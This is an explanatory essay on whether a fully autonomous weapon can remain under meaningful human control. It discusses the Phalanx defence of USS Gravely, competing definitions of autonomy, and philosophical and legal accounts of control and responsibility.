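# Can a weapon be fully autonomous and still under meaningful human control?

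## The question and the background it needs

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. It fires when its sensors detect something that matches a stored description of a target. The person who switched it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews notes in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Many governments, campaigners and philosophers hold that every weapon must stay under "meaningful human control", meaning control good enough to satisfy law and morality. They disagree about what such control requires, and this matters even for weapons that navies have carried for decades, because some of these already fire without waiting for anyone's approval.

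On 30 January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile that Houthi forces in Yemen had fired at it across the Red Sea. *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Military Times, 2024) reports a senior defence official's confirmation that the ship used its Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact sheet says Phalanx can autonomously search for, evaluate, track and engage a target, then assess the kill. *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* (Lendon) reports an estimate by Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, that the missile was flying at about 600 miles an hour, that the gun fired for two or three seconds, and that the missile was then some four seconds from the hull. At that speed a missile covers a mile in six seconds, so a sailor who first noticed it a mile away could hardly have identified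 it, approved the shot and left the gun time to fire. Navies buy such guns for this reason; *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) describes them as built to respond faster than humans can react.

The Gravely's gun may have been in automatic mode that night, but this is less certain. Army Recognition's *Phalanx close-in weapon system proves critical efficiency in shielding U.S. warships*, a trade publication article, is the only account here to say that the gun "activated autonomously". Lendon doesn't mention the mode. The gun does have an automatic mode, in which it searches for and destroys targets independently and gives priority to those heading for the ship, according to *Close Call in the Red Sea*, an opinion piece in Naval News. If the crew had selected that mode, the question is whether they still controlled the gun.

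Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, asked nearly the same question in June 2013. He described a naval weapon that works entirely automatically once someone has set its parameters, and asked how it differs from a fully autonomous weapon (Hansard, the official record of the UK Parliament, 2013). Alistair Burt, the Foreign Office minister, answered that setting the parameters "is the human element". He said nobody needs to press a button each second to fire at incoming missiles, because the system does that automatically. Lord Astor, a defence minister, had taken the same position on naval defences that March (Hansard, *Armed Forces*, 2013).

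Burt's answer seems to conflict with what he had said earlier in the same debate. He had accepted a definition of lethal autonomous robots as systems which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and he had said that none existed. The ship's defence he then described seems to fit that definition. Having a human set the parameters does not distinguish it from a fully autonomous weapon either. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, had already pointed out that nobody envisages a fully autonomous weapon operating without a human who sets some parameters of its mission. If that were enough for control, every fully autonomous weapon would count as under human control.

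### The apparent contradiction

The case against the crew's control fits into a short argument:

1. A fully autonomous weapon attacks with no human able to intervene.
2. Meaningful human control requires a human able to intervene in each attack.
3. So no weapon can be both fully autonomous and under meaningful human control.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks that a ship's gun can be both fully autonomous and under meaningful human control has to reject a premise. The dispute is therefore about what the words in (1) mean and whether (2) is true.

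Some definitions of fully autonomous weapons rule out meaningful human control. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes them as weapons that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". On that wording, (3) is true by definition, and if the Gravely's crew turned out to be in control of their gun, that would only show that the gun was not fully autonomous. A more recent joint statement, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), defines autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets on the basis of sensor processing rather than human input. That leaves open whether anyone controls them. The question is only worth arguing on a definition of this second kind. Here, "fully autonomous" will mean that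 no human can guide or stop the weapon after activation, though governments and scholars use the phrase in several other senses.

With the definition fixed, the answer depends mainly on whether (2) is true. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes two readings of "control". For some people, it means that an operator monitors the system and makes every critical decision, above all the decision to attack a given target. Others think people can exercise enough control by designing a system to function reliably and predictably, without anyone approving each attack. The first reading supports (2) and the second contradicts it. The philosopher Wood (2026) defends a version of the second. He argues that limits on where and how a weapon operates can give its users meaningful control even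 over a deployment they can no longer influence, and he calls some of the stricter accounts of control "bans in disguise".

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes an intermediate position. It asks for a sufficiently close connection between the intent of the person who activates a weapon and the consequences of the particular attack, and it rejects the idea that humans have control merely because they developed, deployed and activated the weapon. It also says that this requirement need not rule out autonomy, provided the autonomy is limited. So someone can think Burt's answer is too easy without accepting (2).

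Anyone who defends (2) must say that a gun which fires too fast for anyone to stop it is outside meaningful human control, and must then either object to the gun or explain why it may do without such control. UNIDIR cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's observation that many existing, uncontroversial weapons fail one set of minimum standards for meaningful control proposed at a Geneva meeting in 2014. This might mean that the standards were too strict, or it might equally mean that people had never examined the weapons closely. UNIDIR suggested studying Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence system, to find out why their use had not raised widespread concern. In any case, the absence of protest is weak evidence of control, since people may tolerate these systems because they mostly shoot at missiles and rockets and not at people.

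### In, on and off the loop

Military writers describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of decisions, from finding a target to attacking it, and Wood's definitions are typical.

A weapon has a human **in the loop** when a person has to approve each attack. The Reaper, an armed drone that British crews fly remotely, is an example. It may fly part of its route by itself, but the UK government said in a statement to parliament, which Article 36 reprints, that all use of the drone's weapons "depends upon commands from the flight crew".

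A weapon has a human **on the loop** when it attacks without needing approval but a person can watch and override it throughout. An example is a Phalanx in automatic mode with a sailor at the console who has time to stop it.

A weapon is **off the loop** when nobody can guide or stop it after activation. Wood and others call such a weapon "fully autonomous". An encapsulated torpedo mine, a sea mine that releases a torpedo when its sensors detect a target, nearly fits this definition. UNIDIR lists it among deployed weapons that operate without human approval of the specific target. After laying the mine, the crew may be hundreds of miles away.

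These positions describe a weapon in a particular use, not a type of machine. The same Phalanx can wait for an order in one mode and fire without one in another. Time matters as much as design, because a stop button gives a sailor real power over an engagement that lasts a minute but almost none over one that lasts three seconds. If the Gravely's gun was in automatic mode, a supervisor with a stop button was formally on the loop, but the supervision may have made no practical difference for that one missile. Anyone who uses this case against the argument above has to decide whether the crew could really have stopped the gun. If they could, it was not fully autonomous, and the case does not count against (3). If they could not, the gun was off the loop for those few seconds, and it is hard to say whether they controlled it.

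Being in the loop is not sufficient for meaningful control either. In a briefing for British parliamentarians, Article 36 (2015) said that meaningful control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". Wood agrees that an operator who has to press the button for every release may still not understand the machine and the situation well enough to have control. Premise (2) makes the separate claim that a human role in each attack is necessary for meaningful control.

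### Duties in an attack

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, already applies to autonomous weapons, and three of its duties are central to the debate. Distinction requires an attacker to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires an attacker to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking a target again or choosing another moment.

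For a ship's gun, distinction means not firing at an airliner. Proportionality is barely an issue over empty sea, but it matters in a crowded strait, because the gun's shells fall back down and, as Schuster told Lendon, large chunks of a destroyed missile can fly up to 500 metres. Precautions might include checking civil air traffic before selecting automatic mode and returning to manual control when that traffic comes near. A person can do most of this before the missile appears, but not much of it in the last six seconds.

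The UK Ministry of Defence thought a machine could in principle carry out these duties itself. In a 2011 doctrine note that Article 36 quotes at length, the ministry described an unmanned aircraft that fires on the basis of its own sensors, without recourse to higher human authority. It said this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles and the rules of engagement, but conceded that proportionality and distinction would be particularly problematic because both require sophisticated judgement in ambiguous cases. Article 36 replied that the ministry had misunderstood the law. It argued that no formula determines when civilian harm becomes excessive, and that the rules work by obliging people to make a moral judgement and answer for it. The two sides disagree about what the duties are. A reliable enough machine could in principle fulfil them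 if they are duties to bring about certain results, but not if they require people to make the judgement themselves.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, and Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, have both thought about this problem at length. Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that would block any lethal action its encoded rules do not permit. Kasher, the lead author of the Israeli army's code of ethics, approaches military robots through the obligations of soldiers and commanders.

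The duties apply to attacks, so the definition of an attack matters. Article 49 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. Although the everyday word suggests aggression, a gun used only to defend its ship is still used for attacks in the legal sense.

The definition doesn't say how much firing one human decision can cover. According to the U.S. Navy, Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles, so a burst of two or three seconds uses 150 to 225 rounds, and nobody would demand a separate decision for each. It is less clear whether one decision could cover a salvo of four incoming missiles, or everything the gun fires at in one night. Article 36, which wants control over "individual attacks", accepts that one attack may include several target objects. It does not accept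 a weapon undertaking multiple attacks that each require timely consideration of the target, the context and the likely effects. By this test, firing at four missiles that arrive together over open water would plausibly count as one attack. If a fifth arrived an hour later, with a passenger ferry now close by, a person would have to make a new decision.

What counts as one attack matters for (2). If every missile is a separate attack, a gun in automatic mode will often leave the crew no chance to intervene. If the whole salvo is one attack, an officer who switches the gun on as the salvo approaches, and can switch it off between missiles, has arguably intervened. Article 36's list of requirements is fairly close to this broader view. It includes "a positive action by a human operator" to initiate the attack, along with adequate information and accountability, but does not expressly include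 the power to stop the attack once it has begun. The list is explicitly incomplete, though, and the broader view has a danger. If an attack can last as long as the weapon stays switched on, a machine that hunts across a province for a month is making a single attack, and one press of a button would satisfy the requirement.

### How "meaningful human control" entered the debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a response to Lord Astor, who assured the House of Lords in March 2013 that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". Article 36, an organisation named after the provision of the 1977 Protocol that obliges states to review new weapons, had been calling for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots since 2012. In a paper of April 2013, it welcomed the promise but questioned its value because nobody had said how much control there would be, or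 over what. It wanted international law to require meaningful human control over every individual attack. Wood credits the wording to Richard Moyes of Article 36, and complains that the organisation only briefly explained what such control required.

In May 2014, states held a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Though the phrase "meaningful human control" was vague, many states welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion, UNIDIR reports, while others said it needed more work. UNIDIR also noticed that people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks", so some speakers meant control over a weapon system as a whole and others meant control over each use of force. The difference is large. A navy may control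 the Phalanx gun on its ship very well as a system and still have no one able to stop a given burst.

The Geneva experts have since switched to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states had come to find the older phrase too political. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the treaty's members agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but they gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

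## What "fully autonomous" can mean

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon covers guns that navy ships have carried for decades. The British Ministry of Defence has used a much stricter definition that seems to exclude all of them. No international definition settles the matter, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026). *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) adds that there is no accepted benchmark for deciding whether a machine is a fully autonomous weapon.

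"Fully autonomous" can mean that a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input, that it is too complex for anyone to be sure what it will attack, that it can act on a commander's broader intent, or that it governs itself as a moral agent does. A ship's gun in automatic mode is fully autonomous in the first sense but not the fourth, so whether it is a counterexample to the argument in the last section depends on which sense is used.

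### Selecting and attacking targets

The most cited definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The 2012 version had "a human operator" instead of "an operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same. The Red Cross adopted a similar definition in 2021, according to *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee by Enemark, a professor of international relations.

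The American definition explicitly includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can override but which need no further input to attack. A Phalanx in automatic mode therefore counts as autonomous even when a sailor has plenty of time to stop it. The Pentagon's category is thus broader than off-the-loop weapons.

The directive contrasts these weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which can "only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Pentagon's examples of such groups include a particular flight of enemy aircraft and a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) infers that a class as broad as "any armored vehicle" might not be specific enough. It also describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance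 aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the drones start searching the area for single tanks. The directive leaves unclear whether the operator selected those tanks or only the formation, which no longer exists.

An anti-tank mine is a useful test of the definition because it is simple. It lies under a road and explodes when enough weight presses on it, so its target profile, the set of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target, consists of one reading. Once a soldier has armed it, the pressure on the sensor determines which vehicle it destroys, and no person intervenes. Under the Pentagon's wording, the mine is an autonomous weapon. It does not fit the semi-autonomous category, because "anything heavy on this road" is an even broader class than "any armored vehicle" and may include a loaded lorry.

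A mine and a ship's gun both react to sensor readings, though the gun reacts to more of them. Anyone who objects that a mine merely reacts and doesn't select anything would have to say how much processing turns a reaction into a selection. The directive exempts mines from its rules, but the definition itself doesn't exclude them.

The word "can" in the definition causes a further difficulty, because some weapons can do more than their users allow. By some measures, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril could carry out a whole attack by themselves, but an operator makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive that Just Security cites. Just Security concludes that a weapon is autonomous only if it is both able and authorised to select and attack targets without a human. On this reading, an order could make a semi-autonomous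 drone autonomous without any change to its software.

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a weapon is fully autonomous. A 2021 United Nations report described attacks in Libya by the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, without a data link to its operator, and some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's strike missions.

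The directive's wording may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *Defining Autonomy*, requires a review every year after that. CSIS would treat the whole chain of steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. A human decision anywhere in that chain might then affect the classification, even if the drone at the end chose its own target.

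### Automated and autonomous systems

Many writers think a definition of autonomy that includes mines must be mistaken, and they call such weapons automated or automatic instead. Mary Cummings, a roboticist and former US Navy fighter pilot, distinguishes the two in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). An automated system follows clear, repeatable rules and works from unambiguous sensor data, while an autonomous system takes in data about an unstructured environment, generates options and makes decisions under uncertainty.

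She classes Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, and Iron Dome as mainly automated, but says that systems often fall between automated and autonomous. The Global Hawk, an American military drone, is highly automated and shows a low level of autonomy only when it loses its radio link and lands itself at an emergency airfield. She calls the Tomahawk cruise missile a hybrid. It navigates by a reliable form of computer vision that uses digitised maps of the scene and no machine learning.

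The distinction combines two tests, one about rules and one about data, and a weapon can pass one and fail the other. A ship's gun follows fixed rules, but its radar data may be ambiguous when friendly aircraft are nearby. A drone might instead use a learned image classifier, a program trained on labelled pictures to sort new ones into categories such as "tank" and "lorry". If engineers stop the training before launch, the classifier also follows a fixed rule, because it will normally give the same picture the same label. Its data are far more ambiguous than the gun's, since a tank looks different under a net, in smoke or from behind. The gun and the drone therefore differ in degree, and neither is a pure case of automation.

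They also differ in how well people understand the rule. An engineer can write down what makes a radar-guided gun fire, perhaps as limits on speed and direction. A classifier's rule is a very large set of numerical settings, and nobody can tell from them what will count as a tank. Cummings reports that engineers do not know how to predict when such a program will misidentify something. Her example is a deep-learning program that misidentified road vehicles in unusual poses, such as a school bus on its side. Image recognition has improved since 2019, but a commander cannot tell from a lower error rate alone which pictures will cause the remaining errors.

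Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, does not consistently separate automatic from autonomous weapons. He first describes Phalanx and similar systems as "automatic and not autonomous", because they go from stimulus to response without evaluating the decision to shoot. A few pages later he lists Phalanx among "semi-autonomous weapons". The inconsistency is understandable if the two categories differ in degree, and it suggests that calling a gun automatic does little to show that its crew controls it.

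### Uncertainty about what the weapon will attack

In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) includes this lack of predictability in his definition of an autonomous weapon. People must be able to task the weapon with identifying possible targets and choosing which to attack, without human oversight. It must also be complex enough to leave "some uncertainty", even when nothing malfunctions, about what or whom it will attack and why. The first condition matches the Pentagon's definition. Sparrow adds the second to separate automatic systems (his example is Phalanx) from weapons whose behaviour people would struggle to explain without attributing reasons to them.

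Sparrow's second condition must concern uncertainty that arises from the weapon's own complexity, because the use of a mine involves uncertainty too. Nobody knows which vehicle will drive over a mine, but that uncertainty comes from the traffic, and it is clear why the mine will explode. A commander might know every vehicle in a valley and still not know which ones the drone's classifier will label as tanks.

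The condition still doesn't draw a sharp line. A new recruit may be as unsure about the gun as an engineer is about the classifier, so someone has to specify whose uncertainty counts. "Some uncertainty" covers both a drone that surprises its makers once in a million pictures and one that surprises them every day. Sparrow calls the definition rough and ready, and offers it to pick out an interesting group of weapons without first settling what machine autonomy is.

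This kind of uncertainty is different from learning during deployment. The drone described above learned from pictures before launch and learns nothing afterwards. A different drone might keep adjusting its classifier in flight, so that the program that attacks differs somewhat from the one its makers tested. Such learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for autonomy. A mine meets the Pentagon's definition although it never learns, while a system that keeps learning but waits for a person to approve each shot does not. Sparrow treats machine learning as the typical source of the uncertainty he describes, but he also includes robots complex enough to create it without learning. Learning in the field is a separate worry for control, since tests before launch are a weaker guide to how a weapon will behave if it changes afterwards. Directive 3000.09 requires new testing after such changes,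 and Wood excludes weapons that learn in the field from his defence of control before activation.

### Understanding intent and governing oneself

The older British definition is much stricter. Enemark quotes it as describing a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of deciding on a course of action "without depending on human oversight and control". Suppose a commander orders a machine to keep an enemy unit from crossing a river before dawn. To meet this definition, the machine would have to understand the purpose of the order, and perhaps see that destroying an empty bridge would achieve it without attacking the unit. A ship's gun can't do this, because it fires at whatever fits its settings, whether or not that serves the captain's purpose.

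Under the most demanding definition, a weapon is autonomous only if it is a moral agent, which Sparrow describes as having free will and being responsible for its own actions. Bellaby distinguishes between acting autonomously and possessing autonomy. A machine acts autonomously when nobody oversees its decisions, even if it works within a framework that people have given it. To possess autonomy, it would have to be able to govern itself, which includes reflecting on its most basic principles, rejecting them and writing new ones. A soldier has this capacity and can refuse an unjust order. Bellaby doesn't think machine learning gives a weapon this capacity, and calls a learning weapon a form of "highly complex and adaptive automation". He also thinks a weapon with real autonomy would be too unpredictable for any army to use.

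In the table, the gun is in automatic mode. The drone searches for and attacks targets without approval, using a classifier that stopped learning before launch.

| Sense of "autonomous" | Anti-tank mine | Automatic ship's gun | Drone with learned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects and attacks without further human input (Pentagon) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complex enough that its targets remain uncertain (Sparrow) | No | No, according to Sparrow | Yes |
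| Understands higher-level intent (older UK definition) | No | No | No |
| Governs itself as a moral agent | No | No | No |

Only Sparrow's definition counts some of the three weapons as autonomous and not others. The Pentagon's includes even the mine, and a definition that requires moral agency excludes every existing weapon. Sparrow similarly notes that if autonomous weapons are just sophisticated landmines, it is hard to see why they are controversial, and if weapons must have human capacities to count as autonomous, there may seem to be nothing to worry about yet.

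### How a state can deny having autonomous weapons

A government's choice of definition can make it easier to deny having autonomous weapons. Enemark quotes an assurance from the UK Ministry of Defence that it has no lethal autonomous weapons in operation and no plans to develop any. He presumes that the ministry was using its strict definition, which makes the assurance easy to give because only some highly sophisticated future AI would qualify. Under the American definition, an automatic gun on a British warship would be enough to cast doubt on the assurance. Alistair Burt's denial in 2013 was harder to defend because he had accepted a definition close to the American one.

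Such a denial can be honest, but it misleads anyone who has the wider definition in mind. Enemark recommended that the government bring its definition closer to those of the United States and the Red Cross. He also objected to defending a weapon as not "fully autonomous", because handing only some of its functions to AI may reduce human control too much.

A demanding definition can also let a state support a ban without giving up any weapon it has or is likely to build. China publicly backed a ban in 2018, but Hepworth and colleagues note that it tied its support to criteria they consider technologically and logically implausible.

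The official American definition of an autonomous weapon is broad, but officials can word a denial so that it covers fewer weapons. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, whose report appears as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the department's "AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons without mentioning AI, so the statement could be true while Phalanx guns select and strike targets autonomously, if the official doesn't count their software as AI. According to the same report, revised targeting doctrine approved in April says that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

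The strict British wording may also become less useful for denials. Just Security describes "agentic warfare", a term from the company Scale AI for using AI systems that would plan, test and execute actions in several steps. It is debatable whether such software understands intent, but a ministry could no longer treat that possibility as obviously remote.

### Which senses leave the question open

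If a weapon has to be a moral agent to count as fully autonomous, then a fully autonomous weapon can't be under meaningful human control in any ordinary sense. People might command it as they command soldiers, but it could reject its orders, and whoever activated it could not ensure the attack matched their intent.

The older British sense of "fully autonomous" allows for human control in principle, since a junior officer can act on a superior's intent without supervision and still obey an order to stop. But no existing defence system understands intent, as this sense requires, so none is an example of a weapon that is both fully autonomous and under control.

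The Pentagon's definition makes the question too easy, because it includes some weapons whose supervisor has time to watch and override them. These can satisfy even premise (2) of the argument, which requires a human to be able to intervene in each attack. The Department of Defense itself requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which no weapon could do if autonomy excluded such judgment. But a gun that its crew can stop is not off the loop, so it doesn't test the argument.

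The question is open for weapons that meet the Pentagon's definition and that nobody can stop in time, such as a mine, a gun in the last seconds before impact or a drone out of radio contact. Sparrow's condition makes it harder to answer yes. A captain who can't stop a gun may still know what will make it fire, but the person who launches a drone may not know what its classifier will identify as a tank. How much this matters depends on whether control requires foreseeing each target, or only making sure every possible target is one the commander would be right to attack.

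## What makes human control meaningful

A person can approve every shot that a weapon fires and still have little control over it. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, imagine someone who has orders to press a button that fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. This person is in the loop, because the weapon can't fire until the button is pressed, but knows nothing about the target or why the bulb lit up. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range gets all her information about the target from sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre think she does have meaningful control, because she uses that information, and her knowledge of the missile and the situation, to judge whether the shot is lawful.

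*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes American delegates in Geneva as saying that an operator who presses a button by reflex might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little or no judgment. This helps explain why American policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and avoids the word "control".

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) compares an expert archer, who senses the wind and waits for a lull before shooting, with a novice who shoots rashly. Both let go of the string, but only the expert has meaningful control, so the final act matters less than what comes before it. Neither archer can affect the arrow in flight, so the expert's control can't be an ability to intervene. However, a ship's gun in automatic mode selects its target after a human activates it, unlike an arrow after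 release. The example therefore casts doubt on premise (2), that control requires a human able to intervene in each attack, but doesn't refute it for autonomous weapons.

### Control over individual attacks

Article 36's 2013 list required "adequate information" about the target area, why an object was identified as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. The person watching the light bulb has none of this information.

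Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the Geneva experts, expanded the list. Their key elements are:

- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The weapon works as expected within known limits, avoids catastrophe when it breaks down, and allows an operator to find out why it acted as it did.
- Accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
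- Timely human action and a potential for timely intervention. A person has to start the weapon while the information behind that decision is still relevant.
- Accountability to a certain standard, so that people know they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

People must have meaningful control over each attack. Roff and Moyes base this on Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They infer that the drafters wanted people to judge each attack individually. A general who approves a campaign can't make that judgment for the attacks within it, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. This requirement is meant to stop armies from stretching the word "attack", because the longer and wider an attack is, the less its commander can know about the circumstances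 of each strike. But Roff and Moyes concede that the law doesn't settle how long an attack may last or how far apart its targets may be. They also leave the question of how much predictability or information is enough to political negotiation.

They are less clear about intervention. For systems faster than people, they ask for "some feature for timely intervention by either another system, process, or human", and add that "timely" can mean picoseconds. No human can act that fast, yet they also write that the key is to have people who are capable of action and intervention. The two statements are consistent if a person must be able to start and stop the whole process, but an automatic cut-off may stop it when a person couldn't act in time. On that reading, a person doesn't have to be able to intervene during the attack itself, as long as another system or process can.

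### Informed decisions and tested weapons

Horowitz and Scharre argued that a definition of meaningful control is impractical if it rules out existing weapons whose use is uncontroversial, and that such a definition also misses what is new about autonomy. They therefore rejected the standard proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts campaigning against autonomous weapons. That standard requires a commander to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack". It is a strong form of premise (2). Horowitz and Scharre replied that even a thrown rock cannot be called back, and that commanders have lacked real-time awareness of the target area since at least the catapult.

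Their own account of meaningful human control has three components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that the operators can control its use effectively. None of these components requires a human to be able to intervene after launch. A missile that nobody can recall may still be under meaningful control, because a trained operator knows how it will behave and what its limits are.

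The comparison with a rock is a good argument against requiring that people be able to recall every projectile, but it is weaker when applied to a gun that stays switched on. A rock lands within seconds, near something its thrower could aim at, whereas the gun may fire an hour after an officer selects automatic mode, at an object that was nowhere near at the time. Horowitz and Scharre seem to allow for this. They count automatic defences, which at least 30 countries had by 2015, as under meaningful control because people set the rules of engagement, decide when to activate the system and supervise it in real time, ready to turn it off if the context changes. Their judgement therefore depends partly on a supervisor who can step in between engagements. They don't discuss a defence system that nobody supervises, though one might satisfy their three components if its surroundings hardly changed.

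Horowitz and Scharre's definition may also be circular, because they required in advance that it fit weapons in uncontroversial use, and they counted automatic defences among these. The definition will therefore not persuade anyone who doubts that crews control such systems. In the same paper, they even cite a defence system, the Patriot missiles that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, as a real example of an error for which no human may be responsible.

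### Guidance control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the kind of control that makes people responsible for their ordinary actions and extend it to machines. They draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. Whether she has this control depends on the mechanism that leads to the action, such as a process of deliberation.

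The mechanism must first be "moderately reason-responsive". This means that, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, a person acting on it would recognise strong reasons to act or to refrain and would behave accordingly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic who sees that someone outside needs rescuing. He knows he ought to help, but his phobia makes it extremely difficult to go out, so his mechanism does not respond properly to a reason he accepts.

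The mechanism must also be the agent's own. She must have taken responsibility for it, which means seeing that her decisions affect the world and that others may have moral reactions to her because of this. She must base both beliefs on appropriate evidence. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, knowing that the result is random, is still responsible for the outcome. But a victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons through a mechanism that isn't her own.

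The first condition concerns what the mechanism would do in different circumstances, and the agent need not be able to bring those circumstances about. A person can therefore have guidance control over an action she cannot change at the time. This makes the theory attractive to anyone who wants to explain control over a weapon that nobody can stop.

### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza focused mainly on mechanisms inside a person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also count the machines through which people act, so a captain's mechanism for defending her ship includes the gun, its radar, the crew and their displays. They turn the two conditions of guidance control into two necessary conditions of meaningful human control.

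The **tracking** condition is that a system must respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to whichever human moral reasons bear on the situation. It doesn't matter how many layers of software or hardware lie between a human and the final effects. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief is knowledge only if it would follow the facts had they been different. Suppose a commander relies on a system to detect children at a target. Tracking requires two things of it:

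1. If no children were there, the system would not report any.
2. If children were there, the system would report them.

Meaningful human control requires more than a correct report on a given occasion. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and seemed to make no mistakes. It was detecting snow, which appeared in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Perfect reliability isn't necessary, but people have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

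The system must respond to human reasons as well as facts. If the people at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons might change, and the system's behaviour should then change too.

The **tracing** condition is that the system's actions should be traceable to a proper moral understanding by at least one human who helps to design, program, operate or deploy it. The same person must understand, or be in a position to understand, both (a) what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and (b) that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and their own role. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although everyone means well, nobody satisfies the condition,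 which creates a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

Part (a) may be hard to meet. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the staff could deactivate it at once, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. Part (b) can also fail, because people who depend on computers for their decisions may come to feel less responsible for the results.

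Neither condition requires a human who can intervene during the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to initiate each attack. In their view, a person can be in control without being close to the effects in space or time. Responsibility can rest on an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver who causes a crash is too drunk at the time to meet the conditions for responsibility, but he met them when he decided to drink, knowing that he would drive.

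The account has two problems as a test of whether a particular weapon is under control. First, its conditions are necessary, but the paper does not argue that they are jointly sufficient, so a weapon that meets both might still lack something. Second, it is unclear whose reasons count. The tracked reasons may belong to a designer or a legislator, and they may even be bad ones. In one of the paper's examples, a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows can't comply with the law of war, and the weapon meets the tracking condition because it serves her purposes. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports the opposing view that the reasons must be normative, meaning that they justify the action rather than merely motivate the person in charge. On that view, the unlawful attack is outside meaningful human control even though the commander is plainly to blame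 for it, which is awkward for a theory that began from responsibility.

### A missile interceptor in automatic mode

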